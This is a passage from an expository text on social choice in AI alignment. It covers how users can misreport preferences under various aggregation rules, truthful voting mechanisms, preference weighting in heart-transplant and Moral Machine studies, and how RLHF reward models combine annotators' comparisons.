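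Dutta and colleagues show that other strategy-proof rules exist if people's utility differences can't fall below some minimum size. But as that minimum shrinks, these rules converge to random dictatorships.

### A lie for each rule

The theorems guarantee that someone can gain by lying in some situation, but they don't show how easy such a lie is to find or how much it harms other people. In the shared-car example, Ben can find a lie that benefits him under every rule. The table measures both people's results by their true utilities and assumes that Ana is honest.

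| Rule | Ben's false report for D, P, M, Q | Honest result | Result of the lie | Ben gains | Ana loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with self-reported need | True utilities, but 1.5 times the need | P | Q | 80 | 100 |
| Range normalization | 0, 0, 57, 100 | P | M | 37 | 38 |
| Variance normalization | 50, 0, 40, 100 | M | Q | 43 | 62 |
| Nash bargaining | 0, 0, 37, 100 | M | Coin toss between P and Q | 3 | 12 |

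For the weighted sum, suppose the assistant asks each user how badly they need the car and uses the ratio of their answers as the exchange rate k. If both answer 1, k is 1 and Ana gets the car. Ben then claims 1.5 and gets it instead, until Ana matches him and gets it back. Ben can always claim more and Ana can always match him, so the claims never settle. A ceiling of 10 would stop the escalation, but both would then claim 10, and their answers would give no information about need. The weighted sum does better when somebody else, such as the clinic, sets k, but Ben can still lie about his utilities for the four plans.

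Under range normalization, Ben only has to report that P is worth 0 to him instead of 20. P's total drops from 120 to 100 while M stays at 119, so M wins. He needs to know very little about Ana to try this. The lie could hurt him only if it made the assistant choose a plan he likes less than P, and the only such plan is D, which nobody wants.

Ana can retaliate against Ben's lie by reporting M as 0 instead of 62. M's total falls to 57, and P and Q tie at 100. This helps her if the assistant breaks ties in her favour. If it tosses a fair coin, she gets 50 on average, less than the 62 she would get from M, so she does better not to retaliate. Ben would welcome the toss, which is worth 60 to him, and he can cause the tie by reporting 0 for both P and M.

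Variance normalization penalizes crude exaggeration. If Ben reports 100 for Q and 0 for everything else, his standard deviation rises from 38.1 to 43.3 and k falls from 1.12 to about 0.99. P then beats Q by 100 to 98.5, and Ben gets 20 points instead of the 57 he would have got by reporting honestly.

Ben can get his first choice, Q, with a subtler lie. He reports 50 for D, 0 for P, 40 for M and 100 for Q. Moving D to the middle and M closer to it narrows his spread to 35.6, which raises k to about 1.20, and Q wins with 120 points to M's 110. His report falsely ranks the parked car (D) above the compromise (M), which is safe as long as nobody else supports D.

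Ana can misreport in the same way. If she reports 50 for D, 100 for P, 50 for M and 0 for Q, she wins the car back, although P now beats D by only 100 to 99.6. If Ben copies her and reports 50, 0, 50 and 100, all four plans tie. A random choice among them is worth about 41 to Ana and 44 to Ben, whereas honest reports would have given them 62 and 57. The car also has a one in four chance of staying parked.

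Ben gains less under Nash bargaining, at least from the lie in the table. He reports 0 for P and 37 for M, which makes M look slightly worse than a lottery between P and Q. Ana values M the same as a 62% chance of P and a 38% chance of Q, and by Ben's report that lottery is worth 38 to him, one more than M. The largest product now comes from an even chance of P and Q, which appears to give each person 50. Ben really gets 60, because P is worth 20 to him. He could do better by reporting 39 for M, which leads to a lottery with an 82% chance of M and an 18% chance of Q, worth 65 to him and 51 to Ana.

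Ana still gets at least 50 after either lie because the Nash solution gives each person at least half of their largest reported gain. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) uses this fact. The proof in the section on Nash bargaining shows that when both scales are set so that the solution gives each person 1, no plan totals more than 2. Ana's best plan is therefore worth at most twice what she gets.

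This protection fails if people can report that a plan is worse than the default. Suppose Ben claims that P and M would each leave him 900 points worse off than if the car stayed parked, with Q still at 100. The solution is then a lottery with a 95% chance of Q and a 5% chance of P, and Ana gets 5 points. If she makes matching claims about Q and M, no plan or lottery is better than the default for both of them according to their reports, so the car stays parked. In Gómez's model, people divide goods and everyone prefers something to nothing, so nobody can make such a claim. An assistant could impose the same restriction on its users' reports, but it would then ignore real harms, such as a plan leaving a user stranded at the clinic.

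### When people divide goods

People can sometimes gain by lying. In the earlier pie example, Ben's utility was the square root of his share, and the Nash solution gave him only 33% because he was cautious. If he reports that his utility equals his share, he gets half the pie.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies two people who divide one good by Nash bargaining. Everybody knows that both want more of the good, so they can lie only about their attitude to risk. Each does best to report as little caution as the rules allow, whatever the other reports, and they end up with equal shares. Honest reports would give the more cautious person less, which is hard to justify, and lying removes that penalty.

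But this result relies on a rule that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie would respect it. In his version, the two people toss a coin for the whole pie if their reports are incompatible in a technical sense. Any division that both value at least as much as the toss can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own report. In Ana and Ben's case, Ben could get anything from a quarter to half of the pie. Whoever can commit to a report first has an advantage, so the outcome depends on bargaining skill, which the formula was supposed to replace.

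With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer. Suppose Ana and Ben divide ten weekday hours and ten weekend hours of car use. Ana cares more about weekdays and Ben about weekends. An *equal-income market* gives them the same budget and adjusts prices until they want to buy exactly the hours available. If all hours cost the same, Ana buys the ten weekday hours, Ben buys the ten weekend hours, and nothing is left over.

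In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) proved that when two people can both lie about their preferences, the equilibria include such market outcomes, calculated from their true preferences. This holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel (1998) found the same for relative utilitarianism with any number of people.

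*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) explains how lies can lead to a market outcome. Suppose Ben claims to value every hour equally, which matches the market prices. Nash bargaining guarantees him half of his reported gain, so he gets at least ten hours of some kind. Whatever Ana reports, she can get at most the other ten, and the ten she likes best are the weekday hours. If she also claims to value every hour equally, she limits Ben in the same way. These two reports leave many divisions tied, so in this model Ana and Ben also propose how to break ties, and both propose the market division.

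If Ana and Ben divide goods and lie skilfully, Nash bargaining and relative utilitarianism can give them the same hours, even though the rules treat honest people differently. This weakens one reason for arguing over formulas. The division is also attractive in itself, because neither user would rather have the other's hours, which each could have chosen instead. But it doesn't favour any particular rule, since Lahiri, in *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities*, gets the same result for a procedure that selects fair allocations.

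Lying doesn't always lead to the market outcome. Gómez points out that Sobel's work contains an example of other equilibria, in which people report utilities that aren't proportional to the amounts they get. Kıbrıs excludes these by considering only equilibria with linear reports. For more than two people, he also assumes that everyone prefers any bundle containing some of each good to any bundle that lacks one. When people instead decide how much of a public good to produce and who pays for it, he finds that the corresponding result can fail without that assumption, even for two people.

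The choice among D, P, M and Q is more like a public good than like car hours that can be divided, because both users get the same plan. The theorems about dividing goods therefore mostly don't apply to it. Equal incomes, like the monthly points budget, also give too little to someone whose needs are constant.

### The price of insisting on honesty

A designer could avoid having to predict lies by choosing the best truthful rule, meaning one under which honesty always gives people their highest expected utility. Relative utilitarianism, which Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) call range voting, would maximize the sum of everyone's range-normalized utilities if people were honest. Their paper, *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, compares truthful rules by the share of that maximum each secures in the worst case.

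With two options, a majority vote gives users no reason to misreport and secures the full amount. Random dictatorship, which chooses a random user's favourite, also gives them no reason to misreport. For the car, it scores 110 points on average, only 8% less than the 120 for P. The loss is much larger in the worst cases. As the number of options m grows, the share that random dictatorship guarantees shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the same rate as for a rule that ignores the ballots and chooses an option at random.

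Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on this with a simple mixture. Three quarters of the time, their rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it picks a random person and then a random option from that person's top √m, where m is the number of options. It secures at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the maximum, which is only a little over 1% when there are 100 options. Lee's *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2013) gives a mixture whose guarantee shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/m^(2/3). It picks a random person, then half the time chooses that person's favourite and half the time a random option from their top m^(1/3).

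No truthful rule that uses only rankings can beat Lee's by more than a constant factor. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove this with a case in which most people have a favourite that hardly anyone else likes. A smaller group likes one other option almost as much as their own favourites, so it has by far the highest total, but it is nobody's first choice. A truthful rule rarely chooses it. The shared car example has the same problem on a small scale, since a random dictatorship can't choose M.

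Truthful rules can make some use of how strongly people feel. With three options, the best rule based on rankings alone secures between 0.616 and 0.641 of the maximum, while one that also uses utilities secures more than 0.660. It relies partly on a lottery from Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz, which picks a person at random and sets the odds by how highly that person rates their second choice. If they rate it halfway between best and worst, they have about a 62% chance of getting their favourite, a 33% chance of their second choice and a 4% chance of their last. Pretending that the second choice was worthless would raise the chance of their favourite to 67% but lower that of their second choice to 17%, leaving them worse off on balance. Hylland's theorem doesn't rule this lottery out, because it may pick something else even when everyone has the same favourite.

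There is a ceiling for all truthful rules, including those that use utilities. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that none can secure 94% of the maximum, using three people with these preferences:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

A rule must choose A at least 54% of the time to reach 94% of A's total, which leaves the first person with at most 0.838. But if that person claims that A is almost worthless to them, A's total drops to 1.6 and B has the highest total. The rule must then favour B enough to reach 94% of B's total, which gives the first person at least 0.88, more than they could get by reporting honestly.

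When there are many options, the 94% ceiling is far above what any known truthful rule guarantees, and nobody has fully described the truthful rules that use utilities. If people may be indifferent between options, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove a much lower ceiling, which approaches zero as the number of options grows. But all these figures describe worst cases. Two people with four plans, especially if they trust a random draw more than they trust each other, might reasonably accept an 8% loss to remove the incentive to lie.

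### Making a lie expensive

Someone who bears the consequences of a false report may prefer to report honestly. Payments can also make people prefer honesty, as discussed in the section on training language models, but an assistant that learns by watching people may not need them.

In the multi-principal assistance games of Fickinger and colleagues, people show a robot what they want by acting, and the robot then acts to maximize the sum of the utilities it has inferred. If people care only about what the robot does later, demonstrating is a form of voting, and Gibbard's theorem applies. Suppose an assistant learns from two users how many hours a week to keep the car in town, and uses the average of what they demonstrate. Ana demonstrates two hours. Ben wants five, so he demonstrates eight, which brings the average to five.

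Fickinger and colleagues found that people can manipulate a common method of learning from demonstrations by giving misleading ones. A computer can quickly work out the best misleading demonstration, so designers can't rely on the calculation being too hard. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers simulated two people moving around a grid. Whether one person did better by demonstrating honestly or misleadingly depended on the other's tastes.

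Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The pranksters faced no consequences for the examples they gave it. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where writing such things has consequences.

Their solution is to let people keep the results of what they demonstrate. Each person then cares about β times the utility of their own demonstration plus the utility of what the robot does afterwards. Someone who gives a misleading demonstration loses some of the utility they would have got from an honest one. If β is large enough, this loss exceeds anything the person could gain by influencing the robot, so honesty is best under every rule. β is large enough if it exceeds the largest possible utility divided by the smallest gap in utility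 between anyone's best action and their next best.

For the car, the largest utility is 100 and the smallest gap is Ana's 38 points between P and M, so β must be above about 2.6. Suppose each user first has the car alone for a trial period, and the assistant then takes over. Both users are certain to report honestly if each gets more than 2.6 trial days for every day that the assistant later decides. To cover one month of the assistant's decisions, Ana and Ben would each need a trial of 79 days. This condition is easiest to meet when the assistant decides for only a short time, and a product that people use for years would almost never meet it.

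A smaller β can still reduce the opportunities to gain by misreporting. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who vote among three options, with ties broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1, so a three-way tie is worth 1/3 to everybody. Suppose one of the others votes for a person's second choice and the other votes for their last choice. The person can then gain by voting for their second choice if it is worth more than 1/3 to them. A third of all possible preferences give a person such an opportunity. If people also receive, once, the option they vote for (β = 1), the share falls to a ninth.

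Even honest demonstrations leave out information the assistant needs. Left alone with the car, Ana will choose P every day and Ben will choose Q, so the assistant won't learn that both find M fairly good. Fickinger and colleagues address this by letting the robot refuse to repeat an action that the same person has already chosen. People who prefer to have good things sooner will then choose their options from best to worst, which reveals their whole ranking. The robot makes its final choice at random, with better odds for options that people chose early. In the worst case, the best option's total exceeds the expected total of the robot's choice by a factor that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

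From a ranking, the assistant would learn that Ben puts M between Q and P, but not his 57. Actions that require a sacrifice can't reveal how Ben's needs compare with Ana's either, because each person weighs a demonstration only against their own other options. In their analysis of voting by demonstration, Fickinger and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities add up to the same total, so they too have to choose a common scale before the robot can combine utilities across people.

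## Combining stakeholders' views on organ allocation and other public decisions

A public programme makes too many decisions to ask people about each one. Researchers therefore often describe each option by a few features, such as a patient's age or the distance an organ must travel, and learn how much weight each person gives to each feature. These weights form the person's *preference vector*. An option's score for that person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Averaging everyone's vectors gives a single set of weights that a computer can apply to new cases.

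The average is a version of Harsanyi's weighted sum, so somebody has to choose a scale for each person's vector.

### Twenty-six opinions about heart transplants

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. The current rule for adult hearts ranks patients by factors such as medical urgency, blood type and distance, and then by waiting time. For lungs, the US has switched to a score that adds up weighted attributes of each patient, and officials are considering the same for hearts. Anyone can take part in the exercise that informs these weights, in which participants judge which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more.

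*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should instead judge what the whole system achieves, and leave a computer to work out which patients to prioritize. Each question in the survey showed two sets of results for the system, and participants chose one or answered that it was too close to call. An algorithm picked questions to narrow down each person's weights, which took about 40 questions on average. In ten further comparisons, the learned weights predicted 76% of a participant's answers.

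The participants were 26 members of academic communities. Fourteen had doctorates, and 16 were aged 35 or younger. Another 22 people gave up partway, and the researchers left them out. On average, participants gave these weights to the six results:

| Result of the allocation system | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donated heart | 0.37 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
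| Share of patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance each heart travels | 0.04 |

The researchers then trained a policy to maximize the averaged score and tested it in a simulation based on records from 2019. It scored 0.441, compared with 0.308 for the current US policy and 0.466 for a policy with perfect foresight. They report that the new policy achieves 95% of the best possible score and the current one 66%, but these percentages depend on each measure's arbitrary zero point. The new policy achieves 84% of the possible improvement over the current one. A much simpler rule, which gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, achieves 77%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the finer details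 of the participants' preferences.

### Scaling every vector to length one

Before averaging, Zilberstein and colleagues divided each participant's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that every participant's weight vector had length one.

This resembles variance normalization, and is identical to it when the six results are uncorrelated across the options and all have the same standard deviation, s. The standard deviation of a person's scores is then s times the length of their vector, so equal lengths mean equal variances. If some results vary more than others, or are correlated, the scores of people with equally long vectors can have very different variances.

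The simulated policies are far from meeting this condition. Moving from the current policy to the new one changed years of life gained per heart by about a third of the scale used in the survey, but changed survival on the waiting list by less than a hundredth. Suppose Ana cares only about years of life gained and Ben only about survival on the waiting list. Both have vectors of length one, but variance normalization over the four simulated policies would count Ben's points dozens of times as heavily as Ana's. As with the shared car, the result depends on which options set the scale, and scaling vectors to length one suits the survey's hypothetical results better than the policies anyone could actually adopt.

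Zilberstein and colleagues mention that one could instead make each person's weights add up to one. This is equivalent to range normalization if one option is best on all six measures and another is worst on all six, because when each measure runs from 0 to 1, those two options score 1 and 0 for everyone.

The choice of scaling rule matters when some people care about one result and others about many. Suppose Ben now gives all six results equal weight, while Ana still cares only about years of life. Each of Ben's weights is 1/6 if weights must add up to one, and about 0.41 if vectors must have length one, so the second rule makes his influence relative to Ana's 2.45 times as large. Suppose a policy change gains years of life but lowers the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities. If weights add up to one, the change raises the score based on the average of the two vectors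 as long as the loss is less than 7 times the gain, with both measured on the survey's scales. If vectors have length one, the loss must be less than about 3.4 times the gain.

The researchers defend averaging because it maximizes total welfare and keeps errors in the individual vectors from growing. But total welfare depends on the scale, and they give no ethical reason for theirs. They use both scales because one part of their questioning algorithm works with vectors of length one and another with weights that add up to one. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2026) argues for using z-scores in a similar method because they provide a common zero and a common unit. Range normalization also provides both, so this argument doesn't settle which scale to use.

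### Measuring what a system does to people

Averaging is also central to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the effects of a system's decisions. Suppose a system must choose which of two patients gets a kidney. The first would gain 10 more years of life than the second, but the second has waited 2 years longer. Compared with tossing a coin, always choosing the first patient gains 5 years of life on average, but the recipient will have waited 1 year less on average. These two differences are the system's *impact*. If Ana counts a year of waiting as much as 3 years of life, her welfare from the system is 5 − 3 = 2. If Ben counts it as much as 6, his is 5 − 6 = −1, so he would prefer the coin.

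A system's impact over many decisions is the average of such numbers. This average is enough to calculate each person's welfare, however complicated the system is. The possible impacts form a solid with flat faces, and total welfare rises steadily in the direction of the averaged preference vector. The best system's impact lies as far as possible in that direction, which means choosing the option in every case that scores highest on the averaged vector. Finding this system is a *linear optimization* problem, a standard type that computers solve well.

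Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum. The scale comes from their statistical model of choice, in which a longer vector means more predictable answers. If Ana scores one option a point higher than another, her predicted chance of choosing it is 73%, while a two-point gap gives Ben an 88% chance. Someone who answers more consistently therefore gets a longer vector and more influence, even if they care no more about the outcome. The fitting method also pulls weights towards zero, which tends to shorten the vectors of people who answered fewer questions. The researchers average the vectors without rescaling them, so a careless respondent counts for less than a careful one. That may be sensible when people are estimating a fact, but it is harder to justify when they are expressing what they want.

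The researchers applied the method to people's choices in four areas. One system they tested was random dictatorship, which picks a person at random to decide each case. A single model can reproduce its average effects by randomizing its answers with the right probabilities. The table compares total welfare under random dictatorship with total welfare under the averaged vector.

| Decisions | People asked | Average size of the majority | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
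|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Survey respondents | 83% | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 2,387 annotators | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 19 stakeholders in a food-rescue programme | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | Users of the Moral Machine website | 71% | 41.8% |

The loss from random dictatorship is larger when people are more evenly divided. In theory it can be almost total, for example when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose, but none of the four datasets came close to that. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on which features should count in an option's favour but disagreed about how much. In the datasets on trolley problems and language-model responses, they more often disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against an option.

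The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable of the four. When tested on answers not used to fit them, the vectors predicted 88% of choices about kidneys but only 60% of choices in trolley problems, where guessing would get 50%.

### Limits on harm

The averaged vector left some of the language-model annotators worse off than if a coin had chosen every response. So did random dictatorship and a system trained on everyone's pooled labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore set a minimum level of welfare for each person. Each minimum is a linear constraint that removes part of the solid of possible impacts, so the problem is still linear.

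With the limits in place, nobody in the language-model data fell below the minimum. Average welfare declined as the minimum rose, mostly because the system had to accommodate a small number of people. Leaving out one of these people would have made the system better for everyone else.

A limit of this kind changes the exchange rate. The resulting system still maximizes a weighted sum, but it gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. A designer who finds it hard to decide how much Ben's points should count may find it easier to require that he end up no worse off than with a coin toss. That minimum doesn't depend on how his vector is scaled, and neither does one that lets each person lose no more than 5% of their maximum possible gain. A fixed minimum for everyone, such as −10 points, does depend on the scale.

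The same method can protect a group by applying the limit to the weighted average of its members' vectors. But a group can stay above its minimum while some of its members fall far below it, so a designer who wants to protect individuals needs a limit for each of them.

### How often a minority prevails

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid harming someone, for instance whether to hit a barrier and kill its young passengers or hit two elderly pedestrians. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used the choices of 1.3 million visitors, an average of 14 each, to fit a preference vector for each person, then took the plain average of the vectors.

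Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how such an average treats minorities. They analyse a population split into a majority and a minority, with identical preferences within each group. All vectors have length one, and the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, so equal length means equal variance and their results also apply to variance normalization.

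The share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. This formula gives the following results when everyone is honest:

| Minority's share of the population | Groups disagree on a third of decisions | On half | On five sixths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | wins 9% of disputes | 7% | 2% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 13% |
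| 40% | 39% | 37% | 26% |

The minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. A minority of 30% wins a dispute only if the gap between its scores for the two options is more than 7/3 times the majority's gap. When the groups want nearly opposite things, their gaps are almost equal in every dispute, so the minority rarely wins.

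Counting victories somewhat understates how well the rule serves the minority, because the disputes the minority wins matter much more to it than to the majority. Simple majority voting on each case would give the minority no victories. Still, giving each person's preferences the same variance clearly doesn't give each group a proportional share of the decisions.

The minority loses even these disputes if the majority reports strategically. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences. If a 30% minority disagrees with the majority on half of all decisions, the majority does this by tilting its report about 25 degrees away from the minority's vector. The minority can do no better than report honestly, and its share of disputes won falls from 26% to zero. The minority also wins no disputes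 in any other case where there is a pair of reports, one from each group, that are each best given the other. For a 30% minority, no such pair exists if the groups disagree on more than about 86% of decisions, so at least one group can always gain by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues also argue, less formally, that the minority can lose its disputes this way without anyone colluding, as long as people know the size of each group and the direction of the average.

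Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to lie, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship is also strategy-proof and would let a 30% minority win 30% of disputes. Feffer and colleagues note the old objection that it leaves major decisions too much to chance, and the 41.8% loss on the Moral Machine data suggests that it would also lead to large losses.

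In organ allocation, people can manipulate patients' features as well as the weights. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 policy that gave higher priority to patients supported by a balloon pump, a device that helps the heart circulate blood. After the change, the share of transplant patients with the pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some of the increase may have had good medical reasons, but the pump carries risks. Better weights wouldn't prevent this, so the researchers recommend relying more on features that are hard to manipulate and auditing some cases at random.

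### The people consulted and the people affected

Most of the people in these studies were judging what should happen to somebody else. The heart study surveyed members of academic communities, and its calculation represents patients only through figures such as survival rates. The Moral Machine collected answers from anyone who visited the website. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reuses those answers and gives each of 137 countries one vector, so each country counts as one voter, whether its vector is based on a thousand scenarios or many more. The 19 people in the food-rescue data had a closer connection to the decisions because they were stakeholders in the programme.

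This changes what "welfare" and "harm" mean in the results. Wojtowicz and colleagues guarantee that no person falls below a minimum, but in the kidney data that person is a respondent who dislikes the system's choices. A patient who dies waiting for a kidney has no vector in the average, so the minimum doesn't directly protect them. To protect patients, a designer has to set limits on their outcomes, such as a minimum transplant rate for people who are hard to match.

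Who is surveyed also affects which scale seems fair. Equal influence is easier to defend when respondents have nothing personal at stake, because it doesn't override anyone's greater need. Including people on the waiting list would add knowledge that the academics lack. But those people would have far more at stake than other respondents, and each would have a reason to exaggerate the importance of whatever favours patients like them.

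## Training one language model on many people's preferences

The kidney and heart studies estimated a separate preference vector for each person and then combined the vectors. Developers of language models usually skip the first step. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers two at a time. Developers then fit one scoring function, the *reward model*, to everyone's choices at once, which implicitly applies a rule for combining their preferences.

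### From comparisons to one reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, the developers train the language model further to raise the average reward of its answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

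The reward usually comes from the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that an annotator picks answer y over answer z depends only on the gap between their rewards:

chance of picking y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

If 60% of annotators pick y, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41. The formula suits annotators who share one taste and sometimes make mistakes, but it gives the same gap if 60% are certain that y is better and 40% are certain that it is worse.

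An answer's *Borda score* is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that, with unlimited data and a free choice of reward for each answer, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda scores. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its win rate in the data. Predicted win rates rise with reward, so answers that win more often get higher rewards.

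Suppose the four plans for the car are answers to a prompt, and Ana and Ben always pick the plan they prefer and split ties evenly. P and M each win 67% of their comparisons, Q wins 58% and D wins 8%, so P and M get the same reward. The comparisons don't measure how strongly anyone feels about M. Ana and Ben would make the same choices if they both rated M at 95 or both rated it at 25, so P and M would still tie, even though M's total would be 190 points in the first case and 50 in the second.

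The result also depends on which answers the annotators see. If they also see a slightly worse version of the compromise, worth 61 to Ana and 56 to Ben, M wins overall, because M always beats the new answer and P beats it half the time. Adding a slightly worse version of Ana's errand instead would make P win. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many such near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, which solves the problem once somebody has decided how to measure closeness.

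Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks answers by how many others they beat in these votes, which is the *Copeland rule*, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

The last stage of training can exaggerate differences in reward between answers. In theory, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward), where a larger β means stronger training. If a model starts out giving y and z equally often and 60% of annotators prefer y, the trained model gives y 60% of the time with a β of 1 and 98% of the time with a β of 10.

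### What the comparisons leave out

Real annotators are less consistent than Ana and Ben, so their choices reflect a little of how strongly they feel. Someone who hardly cares picks almost at random, so weak preferences partly cancel out. But a 5-point gap already makes the choice 99% predictable, so a 50-point gap can't add much. If 60 people prefer y by 5 points and 40 prefer z by 50 points, y wins about 60% of the comparisons, although z is better in total, by 2,000 points to 300.

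*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as the target for a reward model. It again bases the common scale on how consistently people choose, as does the impact study by Wojtowicz and colleagues. They also show that RLHF balances welfare effects only on average across its training sources. Even if we accept that scale, Halpern and colleagues show that pairwise win rates can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility, because different populations can produce the same win rates.

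Researchers measure the possible loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a number η describes how reliably people pick what they prefer. Without the penalty for drifting, the distortion of RLHF grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to its square. So the worst case gets worse as annotators become more reliable, because their choices reveal less about how much they care. Oko and colleagues seem to view RLHF more favorably in a later paper subtitled "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner", which *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites.

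*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves a distortion of about η/2, the lowest possible with this kind of data. It looks for a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other model, and is unrelated to Nash bargaining. When majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes the answers in the cycle instead of picking one arbitrarily. It can't settle the dispute over the car because the vote is evenly split between any two of P, M and Q, so any mixture of them qualifies.

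Collecting slightly more information from each person can help more than changing the formula for combining preferences. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities prefers the first. With one comparison per person, developers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of tastes. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

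### When a unanimous preference gets the lower reward

A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it scores answers by their features rather than giving each one an independent score. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that the best-fitting reward can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked answer. Their result covers *linear* rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results.

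The following example adapts their construction as presented in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Suppose a reward model scores answers only on detail and warmth, both measured relative to answer C. Ana likes both equally, while Ben dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Two annotators with Ana's taste and one with Ben's compare answers A, B and C.

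| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Ana's score | Ben's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N (new) | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.94 |

A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by two votes to one. The best fit therefore makes the reward gap between A and B equal to the gap between B and C. Detail rises by one from C to B and again from B to A, so it can account for both gaps, and warmth gets a weight of zero. All three annotators would prefer the new answer, N, to C, but N gets a lower reward than C because it has less detail.

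Including N in the training comparisons doesn't always help. If N is very close to C, at −0.002 for detail and 0.003 for warmth, the best fit still ranks N below C after all three annotators have compared every pair. This is because the disputed comparisons limit how large the weights can get, and the unanimous choice between N and C has little effect on them when the two answers are nearly identical.

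Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist with two more flexible kinds of reward: polynomials of any fixed degree, and simple neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters have suitable limits. They get better results by changing the data. If the differences between the compared answers are spread evenly over all directions and have equal lengths, then under some further assumptions the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, though it can still contradict majorities.

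Ge and colleagues had proposed a different repair, which fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order and places an answer next only if some linear reward can rank it there without violating a unanimous preference. This works when a linear reward can represent each annotator's ranking, but some rankings can't be represented that way. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, for example, no linear reward can put the middle one first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops the assumption. It adds a separate correction to each answer's reward and looks for the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as cycles allow.

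These corrections don't help with a new answer, so a second version of the method also penalizes the linear part for ranking pairs wrongly. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, the resulting linear reward violated unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often than the standard fit.

None of this shows how often deployed models get unanimous preferences wrong. Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, and developers often train the features along with the reward. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer could then be better than another on every principle and still get a lower reward.

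### Groups that submit their own rewards

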